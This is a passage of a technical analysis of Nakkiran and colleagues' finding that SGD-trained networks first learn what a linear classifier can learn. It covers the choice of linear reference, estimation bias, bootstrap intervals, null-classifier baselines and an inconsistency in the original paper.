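The simplest target for the reference is the true label. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the training labels for three of their four tasks: the digits, animals versus objects, and an artificial task with 100 input numbers on which a linear classifier reaches about 80% accuracy. They describe each of these tasks as having a unique best linear classifier. A reference trained on labels doesn't depend on the network, so its overlap with the network can't be attributed to how it was chosen.

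This works less well when several linear classifiers are equally good. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 points labeled by the "exclusive or" rule. Four linear classifiers each get 75 points right, and no linear classifier does better.

| Inputs | Points | Correct answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 25 | no | no | no | no | yes |
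| (0, 1) | 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (1, 0) | 25 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, 1) | 25 | no | yes | no | no | no |

Each classifier is wrong on a different group of 25 points, so any two of them disagree on 50. If a network at $T_0$ gives the same answers as A, it carries 0.311 bits about the label (more than the usual 0.189 bits at 75% accuracy, because all its errors fall on one class). The explained share is 1 with A as the reference, 0.39 with B or C, and −1.21 with D. Choosing the reference at random from the four gives an average of 0.14, even though the network gives the same answers as a linear classifier.

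Training on the labels doesn't pick out A either. The usual loss for such a classifier is the logistic loss. The classifier turns its weighted sum into a probability $p$ that the label is 1, and the loss on an example with label $y$ is

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

Alain and Bengio point out that this loss is convex for a linear classifier, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. But on the 100 points, the classifier with the lowest loss has all its weights at zero and gives every point a probability of one half. It is useless, even though four others reach 75% accuracy. Marx and colleagues warn more generally that models with nearly optimal loss may differ considerably from models with a nearly optimal error rate.

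Real datasets also have rival classifiers. In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. They also prove that the share of disagreements is at most the sum of the two error rates, because two classifiers can give different yes/no answers only where one of them is wrong. For two equally accurate classifiers, this limit is 26% of images on the digit task (87% accuracy), 50% on animals against objects (75%), and 84% on the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five (58%). Actual disagreements may be much smaller, but the choice of reference can matter most where linear classifiers do worst.

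For the first five classes against the last five, Nakkiran and colleagues say that different linear classifiers perform about equally well, and that the one the network resembles early on could depend on its random starting weights. They therefore fitted the reference to the network:

1. Find the performance of the best linear classifier on the task.
2. Train the network and take $T_0$ as the step at which its information about the label reaches that performance.
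3. Run the network from step $T_0$ on the training images and record the class it predicts for each.
4. Train a linear classifier with SGD to reproduce these predictions in place of the true labels.

The resulting classifier then serves as $L$ throughout training. In the example with 100 points, this procedure would recover A, and the explained share would be 1.

Choosing a linear classifier that resembles the network, including in its mistakes, raises the measured overlap because shared mistakes raise the performance correlation. The result therefore describes the most favourable linear reference the search could find. A reference trained on labels is not selected to match the network, so it does not raise the overlap in this way.

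The procedure is partly circular, but several things limit how much this can inflate the result. Most importantly, no linear classifier could reproduce the network's answers at $T_0$ if they depended mostly on non-linear patterns. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore call it "highly non-trivial" that any linear classifier accounts for most of the network's performance.

The reference is also trained on one set of images and tested on another, so coincidental matches with the network on the training images wouldn't carry over to the test images. And because Nakkiran and colleagues fit the reference only at $T_0$, one that resembled the network there by chance would have no particular reason to explain the network's answers at earlier steps.

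The comparison with a null classifier shows how much overlap would come from accuracy alone, but not how much the fitting adds, because the null classifier isn't fitted to the network. A stricter check would fit the reference to one network and measure its overlap with a second network trained from different starting weights. If the overlap stayed high, it would reflect something SGD does on this task in general. If it fell, both networks might still be linear, each close to a different rival classifier, so this check can't replace the original measurement.

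Fitting the reference to the network also has a drawback. The fitted reference may predict the labels worse than the best linear classifier does, in which case the network could match the reference without having learned everything that is linearly predictable. Nakkiran and colleagues say they can often choose a reference that has nearly as much information about the label as a linear classifier can have.

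Once a network has fitted every training image, its predicted classes on those images are identical to the labels, so training a linear classifier on those predictions is the same as training it on the labels. Imitating the network's predicted classes on training images can therefore distinguish between rival references only while the network still misclassifies some of those images.

### Training the reference well enough

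An undertrained reference makes a network look less linear than it is. Suppose a network is 75% accurate and gives the same answers as the best linear classifier, with balanced labels and errors spread evenly over the classes. If the reference is instead a linear classifier that hasn't finished training, we can model the missing training by flipping a random share of the best classifier's answers. The reference is then a noisy copy of the network, which reverses the roles in the earlier examples, so the performance correlation equals the reference's information about the labels.

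| Answers flipped | Reference accuracy | $I(L;Y)$ and $\mu$ (bits) | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.189 | 1 |
| 5% | 72.5% | 0.151 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.119 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.066 | 0.35 |

When the linear reference falls five percentage points short, the explained share drops by more than a third, even though the network hasn't changed. The exact numbers will differ for real undertrained classifiers, because their errors are more systematic than random flips.

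A weak reference also moves $T_0$ to an earlier step, because the network matches the reference's performance sooner. Suppose the reference and the network are both 70% accurate at this earlier $T_0$, and each gives the best linear classifier's answers with an independent 10% flipped. The explained share is then 0.76, even though all of the network's information about the label comes from a linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues report shares of 0.74 to 0.80 at $T_0$ on their tasks, so an imperfect reference could account for part of the gap between these shares and 1.

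They trained the linear classifier with SGD on the logistic loss, but they mention no stopping rule or penalty on large weights. Since the loss is convex, SGD should get close to the same minimum from any starting point if it runs for long enough with a small enough step size. This can take a long time with raw pixels, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and SGD is slow to learn weights that depend on small differences between them.

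Overfitting is the opposite risk. Chou and colleagues cite Cover's 1965 result that a linear classifier with $N$ inputs has a capacity of $2N$ points. Below that number, it can fit almost any labelling of points in general position. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the threshold is about 6,100 images. The training set of 50,000 images is about eight times that size, so the linear classifier can't memorise it, though it will still fit some noise. A reference trained on only 5,000 images to save time could reach 100% training accuracy on random labels.

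A common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Chou and colleagues used strong weight decay for their probes so that high accuracy would reflect structure in the features rather than memorisation. They trained each probe for 200 passes over the full training set. Alain and Bengio stopped training their MNIST probes based on accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. Either approach would suit a raw-pixel reference, as long as the settings are not chosen using the test images on which the measure is computed.

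Another way to avoid overfitting is to give the classifier fewer inputs, but this can weaken it severely. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, after averaging each channel over the whole image. At the network's input, this leaves only one average for each of the three colours, and the classifier trained on them was wrong on 99% of images. We can infer little from this about how well a linear classifier could do with all the pixels.

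A reference that learns from the network can be trained on either the network's predicted class (a hard label) or its probability (a soft label). Training on hard labels treats an image with a 51% chance of being an animal the same as one with a 99% chance, since the network predicts "animal" for both. Training on soft labels also teaches the reference how confident the network was. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates the difference with two classifiers that make the same yes/no predictions on every example, although one gives a particular example a risk of 9.3% and the other gives it 40.0%.

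One reason to prefer hard labels is that the performance correlation uses only the predicted classes. Soft labels would make the reference use some of its limited flexibility to match the network's confidence, which doesn't affect the measure. But soft labels contain more information about each image and give less weight to cases where the network was nearly undecided. Nakkiran and colleagues tried both and found that the choice didn't affect their results.

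### Grouping many classes into two

Nakkiran and colleagues combined the ten classes in each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST into two groups. They give two reasons for using two-class tasks: linear classifiers are then the natural choice for the simplest kind of model, and the information quantities can be estimated more accurately from a limited number of images. The choice of grouping strongly affects how well a linear classifier can do.

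The two CIFAR-10 tasks use mostly the same photographs. The first separates animals (birds, cats, dogs and horses) from objects (airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks). The second separates the first five classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer) from the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The second task puts similar classes, such as cats and dogs or automobiles and trucks, in different groups, which helps to explain why its linear accuracy is only about 58%, compared with 75% for the first.

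Ten classes can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so one set of photographs provides 126 balanced tasks, and linear accuracy may vary widely among them. Someone who wanted a large linear part could choose a grouping that follows the overall colour of the images, such as blue backgrounds against green and brown ones. Measuring linear accuracy for several groupings would show whether a result depends on the choice of grouping.

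Grouping classes can make a task harder for a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio's 8% error for telling all ten MNIST digits apart corresponds to 92% accuracy, but the best linear classifier for separating 0–4 from 5–9 reaches only about 87%. This is because a ten-class linear classifier computes ten weighted sums and chooses the largest, while a two-class one computes a single weighted sum and so has only one flat boundary between the groups.

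One could also train the ten-class classifier and then merge its answers into the two groups. A correct digit always gives the correct group, so its accuracy on the two-group task would be at least 92%, or about 0.6 bits, against 0.44 for the single flat boundary. The boundary between the merged groups would consist of many flat pieces, so this would be a richer reference than the one Nakkiran and colleagues use. Both could reasonably be called a "linear classifier", so a study should say exactly which one it used.

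### What to report about the reference

A reader needs the following details to interpret an explained share:

- what the reference takes as input, including any rescaling or averaging of pixels, and the layer and training step if it is a probe
- whether it learned from true labels or from the network's outputs, and in the second case at which step and with hard or soft labels
- the loss, optimizer, weight decay and stopping rule, and the images used to choose them
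- its test accuracy and $I(L;Y)$, alongside the best linear performance known for the task
- how much the explained share changes with other linear classifiers of similar accuracy
- which classes make up each group, and whether the groups are balanced

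## Estimating the measure and comparing it with chance

Once the linear reference is ready, the performance correlation comes from counting. Nakkiran and colleagues use a plug-in estimate, which means that they put the frequencies observed on the test set into the formulas in place of the true probabilities. The procedure is:

1. Run the linear reference on every test image and record its answer $L$ next to the label $Y$. The reference stays fixed, so this happens only once.
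2. Save a copy of the network at some training step (a checkpoint), run it on the same images, and record its answer $F$ for each.
3. Count the images that show each combination of $F$, $L$ and $Y$. Two classes give eight counts.
4. Compute $I(F;Y)$ and $I(F;Y|L)$ from the counts, and subtract the second from the first to get $\mu$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at other checkpoints, closely spaced before $T_0$, and for several networks with different random starting weights.

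Write $n$ for the number of images and, for example, $n_{fl}$ for the number on which the network answers $f$ and the reference answers $l$. In counts, the two quantities are

$$\hat I(F;Y) = \sum_{f,y} \frac{n_{fy}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{fy}\,n}{n_f\,n_y}, \qquad \hat I(F;Y|L) = \sum_{f,l,y} \frac{n_{fly}}{n}\log_2\frac{n_{fly}\,n_l}{n_{fl}\,n_{ly}}.$$

Empty cells contribute zero. As an example, take an imaginary network and a linear reference that are both 75% accurate on the 8,000 test images of the animals-against-objects task:

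| Network's answer / reference's answer | Images of animals | Images of objects |
|---|---|---|
| animal / animal | 2,700 | 700 |
| animal / object | 300 | 300 |
| object / animal | 300 | 300 |
| object / object | 700 | 2,700 |

For the top left cell, the logarithm of $2700 \times 4000 / (3400 \times 3000) = 1.059$ is 0.082 bits. The cell holds 34% of the images, so it adds 0.028 bits to the sum. The eight cells sum to $I(F;Y|L) = 0.038$ bits. Since $I(F;Y)$ is 0.189 bits, $\mu$ is 0.151 bits and the explained share is 0.80.

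The step $T_0$ is also an estimate. In this example, exactly one of the two classifiers is correct on 15% of the images, so the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.4 percentage points. When the network is improving slowly, gaining that much accuracy can take many training steps. Taking $T_0$ from a curve averaged over several networks is safer than using the first checkpoint at which one noisy curve reaches the reference's level.

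### Bias from a finite test set

Plug-in estimates of information are too high on average. To see why, consider a fair coin, which has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Ten tosses rarely split five and five, and any other split has an entropy below 1 bit, so the average estimate is below 1 too. In general, random variation makes observed frequencies look more uneven than the true ones. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives a short proof that the plug-in entropy is never too high on average. When there are many more samples than cells, the average shortfall for $m$ possible cells and $n$ samples is about

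$$\frac{m-1}{2n\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

The correction that adds this amount back is known as Miller–Madow, after the authors of the original derivation.

Conditional mutual information is a combination of four entropies:

$$I(F;Y|L) = H(F,L) + H(L,Y) - H(L) - H(F,L,Y).$$

With two classes, these four entropies have 4, 4, 2 and 8 cells. The eight-cell entropy is underestimated the most and is subtracted, so the total is too high by $(7+1-3-3)/2n = 1/n$ in natural-log units, or $1/(n \ln 2)$ bits. With 10,000 images this is 0.00014 bits.

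Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, gives the general formula while studying a fairness problem that uses the same quantity. If the three variables have $K_F$, $K_L$ and $K_Y$ possible values, all combinations can occur and the sample is large, the bias of $I(F;Y|L)$ is about

$$\frac{K_L(K_F-1)(K_Y-1)}{2n\ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

For the unconditional $I(F;Y)$ the factor $K_L$ drops out, so with two classes its bias is half as large, 0.00007 bits. Subtracting the conditional bias from this leaves $\mu$ too low by 0.00007 bits. For $K$ classes, the shortfall in $\mu$ is $(K-1)^3/(2n\ln 2)$ bits, so it grows with the cube of $K-1$. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, found a matching pattern in simulated recordings of neurons, where limited samples inflate synergy far more than redundancy.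 This lowers $\mu$, which is redundancy minus synergy.

Correcting for the bias is easy, since one only subtracts a known constant. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, proves that for large samples the corrected estimates have the same variance as the uncorrected ones, so one can shift the confidence intervals without changing their width. With two classes and thousands of images, the correction barely matters except very early in training. For example, if a network is 52% accurate and the reference fully explains it, the network carries only 0.00115 bits of information about the label, and the bias alone would lower its explained share from 1 to about 0.88.

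### Ten classes instead of two

A ten-class task has $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ cells. With 10,000 test images, the formula gives a bias of 0.058 bits for $I(F;Y|L)$ and 0.006 bits for $I(F;Y)$. These biases are small compared with the 3.32 bits in a balanced ten-class label, but they matter early in training, when the quantities being measured are also small. A network with 20% accuracy whose errors fall evenly on the wrong classes has an $I(F;Y)$ of only 0.064 bits. If the linear reference explained all of it, the uncorrected estimates would be about 0.070 bits for $I(F;Y)$ and 0.058 bits for $I(F;Y|L)$, and the explained share would appear to be about 0.16 instead of 1. Without the correction, one could conclude that the network starts out almost entirely non-linear.

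Paninski gives a rule of thumb for whether bias or chance variation is larger in a worst-case entropy estimate. For $n$ images and $m$ cells, chance variation dominates when the ratio $n(\ln m)^2/m^2$ is well above 1, and bias dominates when it is below 1. With 10,000 images, the ratio is about 680 for eight cells and about 0.5 for 1,000 cells.

The figure of 0.058 bits is close to the worst case. Accurate classifiers leave many cells empty, because few images make a network answer "ship" and a linear reference answer "frog" when the label is "cat". The bias depends on how many combinations can occur, so we can replace the full counts of cells with the numbers $m$ of occupied ones:

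$$\frac{m_{FLY} + m_L - m_{FL} - m_{LY}}{2n\ln 2}.$$

If images occupy only 400 of the 1,000 cells, but every pair of classes still occurs in the two-way tables, the bias is 0.015 bits. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) likewise uses "effective" degrees of freedom when some combinations are missing. Counting only occupied cells may undercorrect the bias, because some empty cells are possible combinations that the sample missed.

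Corrections of this kind stop working when there are too many cells relative to the number of samples. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares several of them on contingency tables of a network's internal states and the labels. When the number of distinct states was below 5% of the number of samples, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Above 30%, it averaged 3.7 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. The other corrections also failed there, but their estimates looked plausible.

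With ten classes and 10,000 images, a performance correlation has at most 100 pairs of answers, 1% of the number of images, so correcting the estimate is reasonable. With 100 classes there could be 10,000 pairs, as many as there are images. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015), the best of the more elaborate estimators do about as well with $n$ samples as the plug-in entropy does with $n\ln n$. For 10,000 images, that is like having about nine times as many, which is still far too few for a million-cell table.

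Nakkiran and colleagues say that preliminary results suggest their findings carry over to many classes, but they give no figures. Comparing any such figures with the two-class results would require a bias correction.

### Sampling error where the signal is weak

With two classes, chance variation is usually a bigger problem than bias. A different set of 10,000 test images would give different counts. For balanced labels and errors that fall evenly on both classes, the standard error of $I(F;Y)$ is approximately

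$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the accuracy $a$, and the logarithm is the number of bits gained per unit of accuracy.

| Accuracy | $I(F;Y)$ in bits | Standard error, 10,000 images | Standard error relative to $I(F;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.00115 | 0.00058 | 50% |
| 58% | 0.0185 | 0.0023 | 12% |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.0069 | 4% |
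| 87% | 0.443 | 0.0092 | 2% |

The relative error grows quickly near chance because information there is proportional to the square of the network's accuracy above 50%. At 52% accuracy, the network is 2 points above chance with a standard error of half a point, which is a relative error of 25%. Squaring doubles this to about 50%. On the CIFAR-10 task with 58% linear accuracy, the whole first phase falls in the top two rows of the table.

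At exactly 50% the formula gives zero, so a different approximation is needed. According to *Non parametric estimation of joint, Renyi-Stallis entropies and mutual information* (2019), if two variables are independent, $2n$ times their plug-in mutual information in natural-log units approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With two classes, this distribution has one degree of freedom, so 95% of networks whose outputs are independent of the label would score below 0.00028 bits on 10,000 images, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 51%. Until a network is clearly above this level, its explained share is a ratio of two noisy numbers near zero and is better left off the graph.

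For $\mu$ and the explained share, the easiest way to get an interval is the bootstrap. It treats the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new test sets from it:

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ test images, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take the recorded $F$, $L$ and $Y$ of each drawn image together, and recompute $I(F;Y)$, $I(F;Y|L)$, $\mu$ and the share.
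3. Repeat a few thousand times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Drawing the three values separately would destroy the relation between the classifiers, which is what $\mu$ measures. Keeping them together also accounts for the correlation between the errors in $I(F;Y)$ and $I(F;Y|L)$. For the 8,000 images in the example, a large-sample calculation gives the share of 0.80 a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.022 if the two errors are treated as uncorrelated. On the task with 58% linear accuracy, a share near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04 even with 10,000 images, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.83.

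This calculation is still needed when the training is repeated. Nakkiran and colleagues trained each network ten times from random starting weights and plotted the standard deviation as a shaded band. Such a band shows how much the networks differ from one another. If the test set happens to contain unusually many images that suit the linear reference, all ten curves shift in the same direction and the band stays narrow. To cover both sources of variation, one can resample the networks as well as the images, using the same sample of images for every network and checkpoint within a repetition.

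The bootstrap has two weaknesses here. Resampling adds the plug-in bias a second time, so with ten classes the resampled values of $I(F;Y|L)$ may centre about 0.12 bits above the truth instead of 0.06, and one has to remove both shifts. Paninski also warns that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error when there are many cells relative to the number of samples, because they reflect the small variance but not the large bias.

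### What a classifier with random errors would explain

To judge an explained share, Nakkiran and colleagues compare it with the share explained by a null classifier, $\tilde L$, which gives the true label with probability $p$ and a random answer otherwise. They set $p$ so that $\tilde L$ has as much information about the label as the linear reference. If the reference has accuracy $b$ and its errors are split evenly between the two classes, $p$ must be $2b-1$. At 75% accuracy, for example, the null classifier gives the true label for half the images and picks one of the two labels at random for the other half.

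No experiment is needed to find its share. The coin flips have nothing to do with the image, so among images with the same label, the null classifier's answers are independent of the network's. This makes $I(F;\tilde L|Y)$ zero, and the third form of the performance correlation reduces to

$$\mu_Y(F;\tilde L) = I(F;\tilde L) - I(F;\tilde L|Y) = I(F;\tilde L).$$

With balanced labels and even errors, both classifiers answer "animal" half the time. They agree on a proportion $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ of the images, where $a$ is the network's accuracy, and the mutual information between two balanced yes/no variables depends only on how often they agree. So the null share is

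$$\frac{1 - h\big(ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big)}{1 - h(a)},$$

and it depends on nothing except the two accuracies. At $T_0$, where the network matches the reference, $b = a$ and this becomes

$$\frac{1 - h\big(a^2 + (1-a)^2\big)}{1 - h(a)}.$$

Early in training the network's accuracy is only slightly above one half. Write it as $a = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. The agreement is then $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon(2b-1)$. Close to one half, $1 - h(\tfrac12+\delta)$ is approximately $2\delta^2/\ln 2$, so the ratio tends to

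$$\frac{\varepsilon^2(2b-1)^2}{\varepsilon^2} = (2b-1)^2.$$

| Reference accuracy $b$ | Null share when the network is near chance | Null share at $T_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 87% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The null share hardly changes during the first phase, so one number per task is enough for that part of the curve. It varies widely between tasks, from 0.02 to 0.52 in the values Nakkiran and colleagues publish. On handwritten digits, a classifier that partly guesses at random would "explain" half of the network's performance, because both are usually right. With a 95% accurate reference, the explained share would range from 0.77 for chance-level overlap to 1 for a perfect copy.

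### A chance-corrected share

Raw shares are therefore not comparable across tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues print the linear and null shares side by side without combining them. A simple way to combine them is to rescale, so that the null classifier gets 0 and a reference that explains everything gets 1:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0},$$

where $S$ is the explained share and $S_0$ the null share. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects raw agreement in the same way.

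In the example with 8,000 images, the corrected share is $(0.80 - 0.24)/(1 - 0.24) = 0.74$. A raw share of 0.80 at $T_0$ would give a corrected share of 0.79 on a task with 58% linear accuracy, but 0.59 on one with 87%. The correction multiplies the sampling error by $1/(1-S_0)$, which is about 2 in the last case.

The corrected share works only up to $T_0$. After that, the raw share can be at most $I(L;Y)/I(F;Y)$ instead of 1. One could replace the 1 in the denominator with this maximum, but as the network approaches perfect accuracy, the null share reaches the same maximum and the corrected share becomes zero divided by zero.

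The null classifier is a weak baseline because its errors are random, whereas real classifiers tend to err on the same images. A nearest-neighbour classifier, or a second neural network of the same accuracy, would probably also score above 0. A positive corrected share shows that the network and the linear reference overlap more than chance would predict from their accuracies. Attributing the excess to linearity would require a comparison with non-linear classifiers that are no more accurate than the reference.

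### Unequal classes

The null formula above assumes balanced labels and even errors. If either condition fails, we can compute the null value from the counts. For each label, we multiply the number of images with that label by the proportion of them that the network calls $f$ and the proportion that the reference calls $l$. The results are the counts expected in the eight cells if the two classifiers were independent given the label. We then compute $\mu$ from these counts to get the null value. Unlike the coin-flipping classifier, this method keeps the reference's pattern of errors, including any tendency to favour one class.

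Suppose 90% of the images show animals and 10% show objects, and each classifier is right on 75% of the images in each class. Then $I(F;Y)$ is 0.070 bits, compared with 0.189 bits for balanced labels. The null share at $T_0$ is 0.12, but the balanced formula would give 0.24, which would make the network look less linear than it is.

With ten classes, the measured $\mu$ has a sampling bias that $\mu$ computed from the expected counts lacks, because the expected counts contain no random variation. Shuffling the reference's answers among images with the same label, and averaging $\mu$ over many shuffles, gives a null value that includes sampling bias. That bias may still be larger than the bias in the measured $\mu$, because unrelated classifiers spread images over more cells.

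Imbalanced labels also make the estimates noisier. In the example with 90% animals and 10,000 test images, the standard error of $I(F;Y)$ is 0.0045 bits, or 6% of its value, compared with 4% for balanced labels. The 1,000 object images contribute almost nine tenths of the variance, so adding more animal images would do little to make the estimate more precise.

One remedy is to weight the counts so that both classes contribute equally, here by multiplying each object cell by nine. This estimates what $\mu$ would be on a balanced test set, and the balanced null formula applies again if the errors are spread evenly. But the weighted table still comes from only 1,000 independent objects, so the standard formulas for bias and error no longer hold. A bootstrap accounts for this correctly if it resamples the original images and then applies the weights.

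## Does the network fit the linear part first?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their first claim on four two-class tasks. Three use CIFAR-10 photographs or handwritten digits, and the fourth uses artificial data that follows a known rule. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the best linear classifier, converted into bits. The last column shows how much of the training the published graphs cover.

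| Task | Best linear accuracy | Same in bits | Training shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.443 | 48 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.189 | 280 epochs |
| CIFAR-10, first five classes against last five | 58% | 0.019 | 90 epochs |
| 100-dimensional sinusoid | 80% | 0.278 | 24 epochs |

In the sinusoid task, each input $x$ consists of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the label is

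$$y = \operatorname{sign}\big(\langle w, x\rangle + \sin\langle w', x\rangle\big).$$

The angle brackets stand for weighted sums of the 100 numbers, and the two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, are perpendicular. The first term alone would make the task linear, but the sine reverses the label on some inputs. If $w'$ is long, the sine goes through many cycles across the data and no straight boundary can follow it, so the best linear classifier uses only the sign of the first term. A direct calculation gives this classifier an accuracy of about 77%, close to the 80% that Nakkiran and colleagues report.

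The network trained on the image tasks is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the image. It has four layers of 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, followed by two fully connected layers of 2,000 units. There are 4 million weights between the two fully connected layers alone, compared with about 3,000 in a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pixels. The network for the sinusoid task is smaller, with two layers of 256 units.

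Nakkiran and colleagues trained all of these networks with plain SGD on the logistic loss, without dropout or weight decay. The learning rate, or step size, was 0.001 with batches of 64 examples for the image networks, and 0.01 with batches of 32 for the sinusoid network. They chose small steps to examine early training closely. They repeated each experiment ten times from new random weights. They trained the linear reference on the true labels for every task except separating the first five classes from the last five, where they fitted it to the network's predictions at $T_0$.

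The first phase is the training up to $T_0$, the first step at which the network's information about the label reaches the linear reference's.

### The curves up to T0

The main graphs plot $I(F_t;Y)$ and the performance correlation $\mu_Y(F_t;L)$ over training. If the network learned linear and non-linear patterns at the same time, the two curves would separate from the start, because the linear classifier would explain only part of each gain. If it learned the linear part first, the curves would stay together until $T_0$.

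On all four tasks, $\mu$ stays close to $I(F_t;Y)$ until the network reaches the linear reference's performance. After that, $I(F_t;Y)$ keeps rising and $\mu$ levels off. Nakkiran and colleagues also report that in the first phase the unexplained part, $I(F_t;Y|L)$, stays near zero, while $I(L;Y|F_t)$, the information about $Y$ that the linear reference would add to the network's output, falls.

They call the separation "relatively clean (though not perfect)", but in the same sentence they write that conditioning on $L$ removes all of the mutual information between the network and the label in the first phase. Their measurements at $T_0$ don't support this stronger claim. The first two columns below are theirs. The chance-corrected share is 0 for the null classifier and 1 for a complete explanation. The last column is the unexplained fraction multiplied by the linear reference's bits.

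| Task | Explained share at $T_0$ | Null share | Difference | Chance-corrected share | Unexplained part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.093 |
| Animals against objects | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.038 |
| First five against last five | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| Sinusoid | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.072 |

### A mismatch between the paper's text and its table

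The main text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.31 as its example of a linear share and a null share, for the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five. The appendix table lists the same pair for animals against objects, and lists 0.74 and 0.02 for the first five classes against the last five. The version that Nakkiran and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same mismatch.

The formula for the null share, which needs only the accuracies of the two classifiers, shows which is right.

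| Task | Null share from the formula | Null share in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Animals against objects | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| First five against last five | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid | 0.34 | 0.27 |

A null share of 0.31 is impossible for a task with 58% linear accuracy, because the formula gives at most 0.026 at that accuracy. The appendix table must therefore be correct about this task, and the text names the wrong task.

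The formula matches the other two CIFAR-10 and sinusoid entries less closely. A null share of 0.31 would correspond to a linear accuracy of about 78%, where the paper gives 75%, and 0.27 to about 77%, where it gives 80%. The paper's linear accuracies are approximate, so rounding may explain much of the difference.

The mistake in the text makes the result for the first five classes against the last five look weaker than it is. The true gap between the linear and null shares is 0.72, not 0.49.

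### Is it "almost all"?

Nakkiran and colleagues claim that a linear classifier explains almost all of the network's performance up to $T_0$. At $T_0$, the linear classifier leaves 20% to 26% of the network's information about the label unexplained, so "most" would be more accurate than "almost all".

Because $\mu$ is symmetric and both classifiers have the same total information about the label at $T_0$, the network is also missing a fifth to a quarter of the linear classifier's information when it reaches that classifier's performance. It makes up for this with an equal amount of information about the label that the linear classifier lacks.

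We can translate the shares into numbers of test examples, again assuming balanced labels and evenly spread errors:

| Task | Examples on which the network and the linear reference disagree at $T_0$ | Disagreement if their errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13% | 23% |
| Animals against objects | 15% | 38% |
| First five against last five | 20% | 49% |
| Sinusoid | 17% | 32% |

When separating animals from objects, the network and the reference classifier disagree on roughly one photograph in seven. That is far fewer disagreements than chance would produce, but too many to treat the network as a copy of the reference.

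The graphs make the gap look smaller than it is because their axes cover the whole of training. On animals against objects, the unexplained part at $T_0$ is about 0.04 bits, which is a fifth of the network's information at that point. The axis runs to 0.7 bits, so the gap between the two curves is only about a twentieth of the graph's height.

The share at $T_0$ is cumulative, so it can hide a change within the first phase. Suppose that the linear reference explains everything the network has learned until the network has half of the reference's information, and that the share then declines to 0.80 at $T_0$. Over the rest of the phase, $\mu$ would rise by only 0.3 while the network gained the remaining 0.5, so the linear reference would account for only 60% of the later gains. The published shares are for $T_0$ alone, so we can't tell from them whether the non-linear learning started early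 or only shortly before the network caught up. Reporting the share at a few earlier steps would answer this.

An imperfectly trained reference classifier could account for some of the unexplained part. To find out how much, one could train two linear classifiers on separate halves of the training set and measure how much of one's performance the other explains. If they explained only 85% of each other's performance, a network with 80% of its performance explained would be almost as close to linear as the method can detect. If they explained 99%, the network's unexplained 20% would have to come from something non-linear or from a different linear classifier of similar accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues report no such comparison.

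### Which task gives the best evidence?

MNIST has one of the two highest explained shares but gives the weakest evidence, because the null share is already about half. After correction for chance, the excess over the null share is only 0.56 of the maximum possible.

The linear reference exceeds the null share by the most on the task of separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. It explains 74% of the network's performance there, while a classifier with random errors explains 2%. But Nakkiran and colleagues fitted the reference to the network on this task, and 2% is too low a baseline for a reference chosen for its resemblance to the network. This result is also the least precise of the four, with a standard error of around 0.04.

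The animals-against-objects task deserves the most weight because its reference was trained only on the labels, it uses ordinary photographs, and the standard error of the share is only about 0.016. Its chance-corrected share of 0.71 is nearly the same as the 0.73 for the first five classes against the last five. The sinusoid task also has a reference trained on labels, but its label combines a linear term and a wave by design, so it is weaker evidence about natural data.

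### Was the finding new?

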